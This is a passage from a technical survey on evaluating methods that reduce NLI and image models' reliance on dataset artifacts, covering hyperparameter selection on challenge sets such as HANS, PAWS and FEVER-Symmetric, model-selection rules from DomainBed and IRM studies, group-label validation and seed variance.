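Four of the seven studies are new here. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) has a language model write new NLI training pairs, then filters out pairs whose surface features predict the label. *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2023) trains a small second network that gives more weight to examples on which the main model's loss is high. *CausalAPM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) splits the model's representation of a sentence pair into a part for wording and a part for meaning, and reduces the influence of the wording. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) masks the words that a prediction depends on most and trains the model to give similar answers with and without them.

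| Paper | Setting or choice | Data that decided it | Training runs | Challenge sets for text | Untargeted artifact tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Penalty in the learned mixin | The challenge set | 8 for BERT on HANS | HANS, Adversarial SQuAD, TriviaQA-CP | No |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | γ in debiased focal loss | Default of 2; apparently HANS for a second version | 4 on HANS | HANS, SNLI-hard, MNLI-hard, FEVER-Symmetric | Yes |
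| Utama and colleagues | Penalty in a competing method | Inherited default | 5 | HANS, MNLI-hard, FEVER-Symmetric, PAWS | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Two weights in the product of experts; three versions of the data | Separate best weights for each challenge set | 5, but 1 for product of experts | HANS, SNLI-hard, MNLI-hard, an adversarial suite | In part |
| Korakakis and Vlachos | Length of pretraining, size of the second network | Not named alongside the settings | 5 | HANS, FEVER-Symmetric, PAWS, SNLI-hard, Adversarial SQuAD | No single target |
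| Gao and colleagues | Weight of the wording part, checkpoint | "Empirically"; data not named | 5 | HANS, FEVER-Symmetric, PAWS | Arguably |
| Li and colleagues | Two ways of masking; other settings | FEVER development set, for the FEVER model | Not given with the results | HANS, MNLI-hard, FEVER-Symmetric, PAWS | No single target |

The last column needs some interpretation. Wu and colleagues used a suite that includes spelling errors and swapped sentences, which their filter does not target, but it also includes HANS. Gao and colleagues target shared words, but FEVER-Symmetric tests reliance on the claim's wording.

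Two of the challenge sets are for question answering. In SQuAD, a system has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Adversarial SQuAD adds a distractor sentence to the passage that resembles the question but does not answer it. In TriviaQA-CP, all questions about people, or all questions about locations, are left out of training and used for testing.

### Tuning on the challenge set itself

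Clark and colleagues used the test set to choose the strength of the penalty in their learned mixin, as earlier VQA papers had done, and they call this "an important caveat". They would have preferred a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one. The strengths they chose varied 400-fold, from 0.005 on two synthetic datasets to 0.03 on HANS, 0.36 on VQA-CP and 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, so no single default would have worked for all of them.

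On HANS, this choice makes little difference. The penalty raised BERT's score with the learned mixin by about two points, still below reweighting and the product of experts, which had no settings to tune. The choice matters far more on Adversarial SQuAD, which is scored by F1, a measure of overlap between the predicted and correct answers. The untreated model scored 42.5, the product of experts 47.2, and the learned mixin 42.3 without the penalty and 51.8 with it. The gains reported in the abstract, nine points on adversarial question answering and twelve on VQA, come from the version tuned on the test set. The best gains without such tuning were 4.6 and 9.5 points. The abstract leaves out the paper's caveat about this tuning.

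Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues first left γ, the exponent in their debiased focal loss, at 2 and scored 69.26% on HANS. Then, "to provide a fair comparison" with the tuned learned mixin, they tried five values from 0.5 to 4 and selected γ = 3. HANS accuracy rose to 71.95% and MNLI accuracy fell from 83.95% to 82.76%. They don't say which data they used to select γ, but the passage directly follows their remark that Clark and colleagues selected on the test set. They probably didn't use MNLI validation data, because γ = 3 lowered MNLI accuracy by more than a point.

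They report both versions and mark the tuned one, so readers can ignore it. But they also write that their best result beats Clark and colleagues by 2.8 points. That comparison is with reweighting, which scores 69.19% and is the same loss with γ fixed at 1. With its default γ, debiased focal loss leads reweighting by 0.07 points. Nearly all of the 2.8-point margin therefore appears only after five settings were tried for debiased focal loss and one for reweighting.

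Wu and colleagues report the largest search in an appendix. They found the product of experts very sensitive to two weights, one for the bias-only model's predictions and one for its training loss, and searched a grid of 42 combinations. They list a separate best combination for each evaluation set, including HANS. For MNLI-hard, they could use the development version that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had built. They mention no development version of HANS, so they probably chose the HANS setting by its score on HANS itself.

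Searching so many settings with one training run each can also select a lucky run. Wu and colleagues trained BERT without mitigation five times, and its HANS scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If all 42 combinations were equally good and varied by that much, the best would still score five or six points above the average. Their product of experts scored 63.4%, against an average of 54.4% for BERT without mitigation, so luck could explain much of that gap. Comparing the product of experts trained on the original data with the one trained on their new data, which scored 68.8%, is fairer because both were tuned with the same search.

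The chosen weights show another sign of noise. MNLI-hard has two parts, one with text from the same sources as the training data and one with text from other sources. For models trained on MNLI, the best pair of weights was 0.8 and 1.0 on one part and 2.0 and 0.4 on the other. Such a small change in the test should not require very different settings.

### How far a challenge set can reward reversal

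A model could score well on VQA-CP by favoring answers that were less common in training. HANS is less vulnerable to this because half of its pairs are entailment, so a model that always answers non-entailment scores only 50%. Using HANS scores to choose the mitigation strength can still favor a setting at which the model splits its answers about evenly between the two labels, but completely reversing the model's bias doesn't raise its score.

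A model can score well on PAWS by giving the same answer every time. Utama and colleagues found that confidence regularisation scored 91.0% on the paraphrases in PAWS and 19.8% on the other pairs, and Korakakis and Vlachos list the same method at 40.0% overall. These three numbers are consistent if about 28% of the pairs are paraphrases, in which case a rule that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%. That is higher than the best PAWS score Korakakis and Vlachos report for any model, which is 62.9% from XLNet-large, a bigger pretrained model than BERT.

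Selecting on overall PAWS accuracy therefore favours models that predict "not a paraphrase" more often, for whatever reason. Utama and colleagues show this effect by reporting accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. On PAWS, their learned mixin raised accuracy on non-paraphrases from 9.8% to 51.7% but lowered it on paraphrases from 96.9% to 69.7%. It also lowered accuracy on in-distribution paraphrases by 10.9 points.

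### Choosing a variant after seeing its score

Even a researcher who tunes no hyperparameters can use the challenge set to decide which version of a method to emphasise. Wu and colleagues built three versions of their training data. Z-Aug keeps all of MNLI and adds filtered new pairs. Par-Z filters the original and new pairs separately, then merges them. Seq-Z filters the original pairs first, then adds only new pairs that do not restore the artifacts.

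| Training data for BERT | MNLI | HANS | Average on the adversarial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 83.87 | 54.36 | 71.2 |
| Z-Aug | 84.72 | 62.57 | 74.3 |
| Par-Z | 82.48 | 65.11 | 75.2 |
| Seq-Z | 82.55 | 67.69 | 75.4 |

Wu and colleagues report gains of "up to" 13.3 points on HANS in their introduction. The version with that gain, Seq-Z, loses 1.3 points on MNLI. Only Z-Aug improves MNLI accuracy, and it gains 8.2 points on HANS. Wu and colleagues report results for every version, but a reader who combines the best number from each column will wrongly conclude that a single model achieved both.

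The same kind of choice is harmless in Li and colleagues' results. They compare hard masking, which always masks the selected words, with soft masking, which masks them more often when those words alone predict a label confidently. Soft masking scores better in all eight columns of their results, including the three for in-distribution data, so ordinary development data would have led to the same choice.

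Choosing settings on separate data solves the problem more generally. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared their methods on a hard subset of MNLI's development data and sent only the best one, the product of experts, to the official test server. It gained 1.7 points on the development subset and 1.1 on the test subset. One comparison cannot show that selection caused the difference, but the test figure is the one to quote. Utama and colleagues had to pick one of their five runs for the MNLI test server, and chose the one with the median challenge-set score to avoid benefiting from a lucky run.

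Some variants are designed using knowledge of how the test set was made. For Adversarial SQuAD, Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model that looks for sentences sharing words with the question. They also tried a version that ignores pronouns and numbers, because the distractor sentences never contain those from the question. This raised the score of the learned mixin with penalty from 48.3 to 51.8. Both versions use knowledge of the artifact, which a targeted mitigation needs, but the second also exploits a detail of how the distractors were generated, so it would be less useful against distractors from another source. Clark and colleagues report both and say that the second is more closely tailored to the test set.

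### Borrowed settings and unequal tuning

One setting in *Mind the Trade-off* affects how to read its comparisons. Utama and colleagues explain that they used the default weight for the learned mixin's penalty because challenge sets often have no development set to tune it on. For models trained on MNLI, the default was 0.03, a value Clark and colleagues had chosen on HANS.

Leaving the penalty unchanged avoids new tuning on the test set, but it can still make the comparison unfair. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two methods each reach 68% at their best strength and 64% at a poorly matched one. If a researcher tunes the first on suitable validation data and runs the second at a default that suited another dataset, the first leads by four points. The methods are equally good and nobody has looked at the test set, so the gap comes only from the unequal tuning. A gap of this size is realistic,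 since changing γ alone moved debiased focal loss by 2.7 points on HANS.

The inherited penalty could have helped or hurt the learned mixin on HANS. Other researchers had chosen it by searching on the test set, which is an advantage. But Utama and colleagues used a different bias-only model, and the best penalty may depend on how confident that model is. In their experiments, the learned mixin scored 64.9%, against 69.1% for confidence regularisation.

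The default had no such support for hypothesis artifacts, because Clark and colleagues had never tuned the penalty against a hypothesis-only model on MNLI. With the default, the learned mixin's accuracy on MNLI development data fell from 84.3% to 80.5%, which Utama and colleagues present as a weakness of the method. A smaller penalty might have reduced accuracy less. In Clark and colleagues' HANS experiments, adding the penalty lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points for BERT and by 3.6 points for an older recurrent model.

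The comparison with the product of experts avoids this problem because Utama and colleagues used a version with no strength to set. Against hypothesis artifacts, it scored 83.5% on MNLI development data and 79.8% on the matched part of MNLI-hard, while confidence regularisation scored 84.6% and 78.3%. These results support a difference in trade-off, with confidence regularisation ahead on the development data and the product of experts ahead on MNLI-hard. Confidence regularisation also has no strength to tune, which helps when there is no suitable validation set.

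Later papers repeated the untuned scores without the explanation. Wu and colleagues credit the learned mixin's MNLI results to Clark and colleagues, but the numbers, including the 80.5%, match those of Utama and colleagues to the decimal. Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both list the learned mixin at 60.4% and 64.9% on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, which are also Utama and colleagues' figures. But the HANS score they list, 64.0%, matches Clark and colleagues' version without any penalty. Their row for the learned mixin therefore seems to combine two versions of the method, and its low scores may partly reflect a setting that nobody chose for that data.

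In the second passage, a note under their main NLI table, Utama and colleagues say that they evaluated each model only on the challenge set for the artifact it targeted. They used HANS for the models that target word overlap and MNLI-hard for those that target hypothesis artifacts. Only untreated BERT has scores on both, so the 69.1% on HANS and the 78.3% on MNLI-hard come from different models, and the table doesn't show how either mitigation affected the other artifact. Wu and colleagues go further with their product of experts, using different settings for HANS and for each part of MNLI-hard even though the method and training data stay the same.

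### Many papers, one public test

A group that never tunes on HANS can still benefit from what others learned from it, because methods that score well on HANS get published and become the starting point for new ones. Gao and colleagues began by plotting BERT's predictions on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS against the amount of word overlap. They then trained the wording part of their representation to predict the share of words the two sentences have in common. They list their method as needing no prior knowledge of the artifact, but this training objective very closely matches the artifact in HANS and PAWS.

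Korakakis and Vlachos are more careful. Their method doesn't target a named artifact, but they acknowledge that the artifacts in their datasets are well known, and they call for tests on datasets with different artifacts. Even a general method needs settings, and if researchers keep the settings that work on HANS, the method may end up fitted to word overlap.

The HANS scores do not suggest that reuse has inflated results much. With BERT-base, reweighting scored 69.2% in 2019, tuned debiased focal loss 72.0% in 2020, minimax training 72.8% in 2023 and DBR 68.6% in 2025. If researchers were steadily fitting their methods to HANS, scores would probably have risen more clearly. This evidence is weak, though, because the papers use different baselines and some of their methods also try to preserve in-distribution accuracy.

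Reuse is a bigger concern on FEVER-Symmetric, because each of its two versions has only 712 examples. At an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.8 points. If twenty equally good methods were tested on the same examples, the best could score more than three points above their average by chance, although the lead would be smaller if the methods tended to make the same mistakes. HANS has 30,000 pairs, but many differ only in the words that fill a template, so it provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. HANS remains in use, for instance in *UNMASK* (2026).

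### When a paper does not name its selection data

Korakakis and Vlachos pretrain the main model for three epochs before the second network starts to reweight examples. In describing the training setup, they explain that the model should learn the artifacts first, but they cite no data for choosing three epochs. In a later figure covering zero to five epochs of pretraining, HANS accuracy is highest at two and three. The paper doesn't make clear whether they chose three because of this result or chose it beforehand and made the figure to check it.

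Gao and colleagues give the wording part a weight of 0.15 in the final prediction, a value they say they found empirically. In their sensitivity analysis, weights between 0.1 and 0.3 generalise best, while in-distribution accuracy stays stable. In-distribution data would therefore give little reason to prefer 0.15 to a much larger weight, which makes it more likely that they used the challenge sets to some extent to choose it. They also write that the "top-2" checkpoints went on to the challenge set, but don't say which data they used to rank them. Presumably they used development data, which would be sound practice.

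A paper may have an innocent reason for not saying how it chose a setting. Researchers often keep the first value that works, use a software library's default, or tune on development data in a routine way and leave that out to save space. But the omission leaves the size of any selection effect unknown, and readers should not assume it is zero. A sensitivity plot helps even without an explanation of the choice. If the gain holds across the whole plausible range, the choice hardly matters, but if it appears only near the reported value, the result depends on information that a user facing an unknown shift would not have.

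## How can a model be chosen without seeing the challenge set?

Researchers usually have to choose a mitigation's strength and when to stop training, and they often need a bias-only model as well. They must make these choices without the challenge set if it is to remain a fair test. Researchers have used the six sources below instead. The last is the test distribution itself, and a result selected on it can serve as an upper bound if it is labeled as one.

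| What decides | What it needs | What it assumes about the final test |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution validation | Held-out training data | The best model before the shift is also the best after it |
| Fixed defaults | Values or a rule from earlier work | What suited one dataset and artifact suits another |
| A hard subset of the development data | A known artifact and enough examples that contradict it | The test penalises the same artifact |
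| A different shifted domain | Labelled data from several domains | The test differs from the training domains as they differ from each other |
| Group labels | The artifact value of each validation example | The labelled artifact is the one that matters |
| The test distribution | Labelled data like the test data | Nothing, because it reveals the shift |

### In-distribution validation

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) built a toy version of NLI that shows how this choice can fail completely. The premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the label is entailment if they match. They flipped a quarter of the training labels, then added a second letter to each hypothesis as an artifact. The added letter agrees with the label in 80% of examples in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. A model that compares the original letters is therefore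 right on 75% of the training examples, while one that reads only the added letter is right on 85%. In the test set, the labels have no errors and the added letter always indicates the wrong label. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 85.3% on the training data and 0% on the test set.

The mitigation they studied, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), needs training data divided into environments where the artifact's reliability differs, such as the two halves here. It minimises

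$$\sum_e \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the model, $w$ rescales the model's outputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling would lower the loss in any environment. A model that reads the added letter should be 80% confident in one half and 90% in the other, so no single scale suits both. Comparing the original letters is right 75% of the time in both halves, so one scale is enough. IRM scored 75.4% on the training data and 100% on the test.

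Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. Anyone who tuned $\lambda$ on in-distribution accuracy would choose zero, because accuracy is about 85% there and 75% at the setting that solves the task.

The same reversal appears with real sentences. Dranker and colleagues put a token in front of each SNLI hypothesis and trained BERT with and without IRM. The token matched the label for 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. For comparison, they trained BERT on SNLI without the tokens. The columns give accuracy on test sets where the token matches the label 80%, 33% and 0% of the time.

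| Training | 80% (in-distribution) | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with tokens | 93.49 | 85.16 | 79.16 |
| IRM, with tokens | 92.32 | 87.22 | 83.50 |
| Ordinary, without tokens | 89.97 | 89.33 | 88.93 |

In-distribution accuracy ranks the three models in exactly the opposite order to both shifted tests.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found a larger gap with medical images. Delzer and Bender used Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer. The tint of the images varies by hospital, and they chose a sample in which the hospital matched the label 98% of the time. They trained an image classifier in the ordinary way and kept the version from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. It scored 99.0% on the validation data but 55.3% on a test set with equal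 numbers of each combination of hospital and label, and 9.2% on the worst combination.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that training checkpoints with high validation accuracy often do badly on the test domain. It attributes this to the validation data containing the same artifact as the training data.

### Three rules compared on the same networks

In-distribution validation works much better when the shift changes how the inputs look but not the link between artifact and label. The largest comparison is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Domain generalisation means training on data from several sources, called domains, and testing on a source the model has never seen. In one of the paper's datasets, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

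Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets and nine training methods, including ordinary training and IRM. For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time and trained on the others, trying 20 random settings per method. They then let three rules choose among the settings:

- Training-domain validation holds out 20% of each training domain and picks the setting with the best accuracy on the pooled examples.
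- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with one training domain missing, measures accuracy on that domain, and repeats this for each training domain. The setting with the best average is then used to train on all of them.
- Test-domain validation, which they call the oracle, picks the setting that does best on held-out data from the hidden domain.

They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains for ordinary training and IRM.

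| Selection rule | Ordinary, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Under each model-selection rule, no method beat the average score for ordinary training by more than a point, but changing the rule changed ordinary training's score by five points. A paper that tunes its new method with one rule and its baseline with another can therefore report a gain larger than any real difference between the methods.

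With training-domain validation, ordinary training also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets. On the dataset that includes photographs and sketches, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and more data augmentation than most earlier studies, and they say the older methods might improve with the same changes. Their result is therefore better evidence that earlier baselines were weak than that the older methods don't work.

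Training-domain validation came within two points of the oracle on average, but most of the seven datasets don't pose the problem that artifact mitigations address. In six of them, the domain changes how the images look but probably doesn't predict the label. The exception is Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its class to a different degree in each domain. The chosen models scored about 52% on that dataset, close to guessing between its two classes.

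### Validation on a different domain

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation, by 3.2 points for ordinary training, even though it seems closer to the real problem because it tests each setting on a domain the model has not seen. Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points.

The toy experiment with letters suggests why. If each half of the training data serves in turn as the validation domain, a model that reads the added letter scores 90% on one half and 80% on the other, an average of 85%. A model that compares the original letters scores 75% on both. Validation on a new domain therefore still selects the model that fails the test, because the artifact is useful in both halves. If the added letter had agreed with the label only 50% of the time in the half where it now gives 80%, the model that reads it would have averaged 70%, and the model that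 compares the original letters would have been selected. A second domain helps with selection only if the artifact is much weaker there, or reversed.

Text datasets rarely come divided into domains of this kind. Dranker and colleagues created domains by training a bias-only model and sorting the training examples into three groups: those it confidently labels correctly, those it confidently labels incorrectly, and those where its confidence is low. They could then mix the groups to get an environment with any strength of artifact. For instance, 90 examples from the first group, 10 from the second and 100 from the third give an artifact that is present in half of the examples and predicts the correct label in 90% of those. This makes validation on a shifted domain possible for NLI, but only for an artifact that somebody has already identified.

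IRM's advantage was small on these data and varied considerably between random seeds. IRM tended to beat ordinary training when the artifact was common and strong and the training set was large. When any of these conditions was missing, ordinary training did better.

### The test distribution as an upper bound

Selecting models on the test domain raised the average for ordinary training by about two points and for IRM by about three, which put IRM slightly ahead. The lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM scores 11.7 points higher. On the other six datasets, IRM's average is 1.8 points lower than that of ordinary training.

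So at least some of the 20 settings make IRM much less dependent on colour, but training-domain validation doesn't find them. Someone developing the method can conclude that it still needs a selection rule, but this doesn't help someone who has to use IRM on data with an unknown shift.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to select its settings, and they consider a method incomplete without such a rule. They accept test-domain selection for studying incomplete methods if researchers label the results, limit access to the test data and avoid comparisons with baselines tuned without it. In their own experiments, they evaluated each method on the test domain once per setting, using the final checkpoint so that test results could not influence when training stopped. Because they tried only 20 settings, the result can also be too low, so it is an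 upper bound only for those settings.

### Fixed defaults and a rule for the training data

A default setting needs no validation data, but it has to suit the new problem, and no single penalty would have suited the learned mixin on all of Clark and colleagues' datasets. A rule that adapts to the training data is more promising.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, developed such a rule for choosing the bias-only model. They first added a number to 30% of MNLI hypotheses, and in most of these the number indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly all test examples where the number was correct and wrong on nearly all where it was misleading. A model trained on little data therefore behaves much like a bias-only model, without anyone having to specify the artifact.

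They call this a shallow model. It has the same architecture as the main model and trains on a small random sample for several epochs. To choose the sample size and the number of epochs, they set two conditions:

1. The shallow model is right on about 60 to 70% of the training examples it has not seen.
2. It gives more than 90% of its predictions a confidence above 0.9.

The accuracy condition selects a model that has learned the easy part of the task and little else. On MNLI, guessing gets 33% accuracy and a fully trained BERT gets 84.5%.

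The confidence condition matters for mitigations such as reweighting, which weights each example by one minus the probability that the shallow model gives the true label. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, most of that model's predictions had a confidence of about 0.4. At that confidence, an example the model gets right has a weight of about 0.6 and one it gets wrong has a weight of about 0.7, so the weights barely differ. At a confidence of 0.95, the weights are 0.05 and at least 0.95.

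Utama and colleagues searched 20 combinations of 500 to 2,000 examples and one to five epochs, without using any information from the challenge sets. They used the conditions to choose 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, and 500 examples and four epochs for the Quora question pairs, a paraphrase dataset.

Their version of the framework also has an annealing step, which gradually restores some weight to the examples that the shallow model solves. It raises the shallow model's probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescales them. They used 0.8 as the final power for all three tasks and acknowledge that it may not be the best value for each. The table gives HANS accuracy, averaged over five runs. BERT without mitigation scored 61.5%.

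| Mitigation | Bias-only model built for word overlap | Shallow model | Shallow model with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

The shallow models did about as well as bias-only models that target the artifact in HANS. This is good evidence for the rule, because these scores played no part in the choice. The rule also gives stable results across samples and seeds. Of ten shallow models, nearly all reached 61 to 65% on MNLI development data, with 79 to 85% on examples that an overlap classifier gets right and 56 to 59% on the others. One run stayed at 33%, which the accuracy condition would catch.

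The conditions don't account for the performance lost through mitigation. The shallow model scores 56 to 59% on the examples that overlap can't solve, which is far above chance, so it has learned other things too. Some of them are probably useful, and the mitigation discourages the main model from learning them. With the product of experts, using the shallow model instead of the overlap classifier lowered MNLI accuracy by another 2.2 points. On Quora's own development data, the F1 score for paraphrases was 87.9 without mitigation, 84.3 with a known artifact and 77.4 with the shallow model.

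The 60 to 70% range is also closer to chance on Quora, where there are two labels and guessing already scores 50%. The experiments show that a model in this range works, but not that the range is the best one. For annealing, Utama and colleagues recommend a final power of 0.6 or 0.8 after comparing six values on the PAWS challenge set, so anyone who follows this advice and then tests on PAWS is using a setting already supported by results on PAWS.

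### A hard subset of the development data

Someone who knows the artifact can collect the development examples that contradict it and choose the model that performs best on them, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did for hypothesis artifacts.

In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used hard subsets to choose the size of the bias-only model. Their hard subset for word overlap was the MNLI examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but the label is not entailment. They trained BERT in a product of experts with bias-only models ranging from logistic regression to a full BERT, and averaged three runs. The table shows some of the results.

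| Bias-only model | MNLI development data | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 28.6 |
| Logistic regression | 83.5 | 38.9 |
| BERT-tiny | 80.0 | 45.3 |
| BERT-small | 82.0 | 40.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.7 | 37.8 |

Selecting by in-distribution validation would have led to no mitigation, or to logistic regression if one had to be used, whereas selecting by the hard subset leads to BERT-tiny. Zhao and colleagues made the same kind of choice for three artifacts and combined the chosen bias-only models. They scored 70.6% on HANS, against 67.1% with logistic regression. Selecting by the hard subsets therefore helped, although combining several models may account for part of the gain. MNLI accuracy fell by about two points.

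This kind of validation can only prepare a model for the artifact that defines the subset. One of their three artifacts is negation in the hypothesis, which never appears in HANS, and including the bias-only model for negation sometimes lowered the HANS score. They point out that in most real applications nobody knows which artifacts the test data will contain.

Hard subsets can also be very small. MNLI's training set has only 261 full-overlap counterexamples, so holding out a tenth of the training set would yield about 26. An accuracy near 50% on 26 examples has a standard error of almost ten percentage points.

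### Group labels, and too few examples in the rare groups

Group labels record each example's class and artifact value, so two classes and two artifact values give four groups. A researcher can select the model with the highest accuracy averaged over the groups, or the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. Rare groups then count as much as common ones.

Delzer and Bender tested how well this works when data is scarce. They used five image datasets and made two versions of four of them. In the symmetric version, the artifact agrees with the label in 98% of each class, which leaves two rare groups with 1% of the images each. Each version has 1,000 images, so a rare group has eight examples for training and two for validation. The test sets are much larger.

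They started from image classifiers that had learned the artifact and applied five corrections:

- Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the model's internal representation that encodes the artifact, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises the model for being sensitive to that direction.
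- CFKD alters images until the model changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the true class is still the same, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

For all except CFKD, they chose the model with the best average group accuracy on the validation data. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When accuracy is 70%, its standard error is 14.5 points with 10 examples and 32 points with two. Reducing it to 5 points takes 84 examples. In the symmetric datasets, each rare group has only two validation images, and the selection score is the average accuracy over four groups, so one rare image changes the score by 12.5 points.

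A large search makes this worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher tries 100 settings and each resulting model classifies half of the rare-group images correctly. If the models' errors are independent, each has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four rare validation images right, so about six models will. A better model that is right on 80% of such images has only a 41% chance of getting all four right, so the researcher will probably choose one of those six instead.

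Using validation data to choose a model did not always find the best version of P-ClArC, which has to be applied at a particular layer of the network. It did find the best layer on Squares, a simple synthetic dataset whose artifact is background brightness. On the asymmetric version of a dataset where the model has to recognise blond hair and the artifact is the person's gender, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1 but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On Follicles, a set of microscope images with more examples in its rare groups, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6% on the test, but it would have scored 81.1% with only a different method of computing the artifact's direction.

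Delzer and Bender also ran the experiments with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts of them the model relies on. They usually had to draw the clusters by hand, and for some datasets they got no usable labels. On a dataset of smiling faces with a watermark as the artifact, only 20% of the images that SpRAy put in one rare group, and 58% in the other, had the right artifact label. With these labels, the chosen RR-ClArC model scored 57.0%, against 68.7% with the true labels. Another of the top 20 RR-ClArC models was about as good as the best model from the true labels, so the correction had worked but the validation data had led to the wrong choice. On Follicles, validation accuracy with SpRAy labels was no better than chance for choosing a model, and the chosen RR-ClArC model scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%.

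Sometimes the guessed labels gave better results than the true ones. RR-ClArC scored 79.6% on symmetric Squares with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's guesses. The two sets of labels were almost identical, so the seven-point difference gives a sense of how much the procedure depends on luck.

Group DRO and DFR were less exposed to this because they had few settings to search. Group DRO gave smaller but more consistent improvements, and one of five values for its main setting was generally the best. This supports using fixed defaults when validation data is scarce, as long as the method works well with them. RR-ClArC does not, since its best settings differed even between two versions of the same dataset.

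CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, mostly with settings from its original code and without group labels. But its teacher was a classifier that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, as a substitute for a human expert. The other methods had no such teacher, so it is hard to tell how much of CFKD's lead came from avoiding an unreliable selection step. CFKD also failed to improve one of the two Camelyon17 versions, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

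### Methods that claim to need no group labels

Many mitigations avoid using group labels in training by guessing which examples contradict the artifact. JTT, for example, trains a model for a while and then retrains with more weight on the examples it got wrong. The guess depends on when the first stage stops, because a large network eventually fits almost every training example. According to *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), researchers typically choose the stopping epoch using validation data with group labels, which brings back the supervision the method was meant to avoid. Delzer and Bender add that the original papers on JTT and Group DRO often had plenty of rare-group examples for validation, so their results may overstate how well the methods work without such examples. Utama and colleagues' shallow model also relies on early training, but they use their two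 conditions instead of a labelled validation set.

Kumar proposes to avoid the stopping problem by waiting until training has finished. The idea is that a fully trained network uses the artifact to classify most examples and memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its predictions on the exceptions fragile. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose prediction changes. The flagged and unflagged images in each class form two groups, and a second round of training draws equally from all the groups.

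Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the artifact is the background, which is either water or land. Blurring flagged about 70% of the images in the two rare groups, but 7.3% and 3.5% of those in the two common groups. Because the common groups are much larger, 293 of the 462 flagged images were false alarms. The method can tolerate this many false alarms, since waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but, as Kumar's figures imply, about 13% of the samples in the second round. They would make up 25% if the true groups were used.

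| Sampling in training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 57.3 |
| Groups from blurring | 88.9 | 80.8 |
| True groups | 92.3 | 85.8 |

Blurring closes 82% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and training with true groups. The three models share their architecture, initial weights, optimiser and number of epochs, so the comparison is fair in those respects.

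The procedure uses no group labels, but its settings still have to be chosen. The main one is the blur width, 21 pixels. Kumar explains this as about a tenth of the image, enough to destroy fine detail but keep the colours and coarse shapes. Kumar tried no other widths in this procedure and does not say how the optimiser settings and number of epochs were chosen. The results come from one dataset and one seed. Nothing suggests that Kumar tuned the blur on the rare groups, but Waterbirds is a well-known benchmark whose artifact survives blurring and whose birds differ partly in fine detail. If the artifact were a faint watermark or a texture, blurring could remove it and change the predictions on the common groups instead. Running the method on a dataset with such an artifact, using the same rule for the blur width, would test whether it can do without labels.

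## Is the gain larger than the difference between random seeds?

Two training runs of the same method can differ on a challenge set by more than the gain a paper reports, even when only the random seed changes. The seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. Clark and colleagues noticed this variation on HANS in 2019, and two studies soon measured it.

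### One hundred copies of BERT

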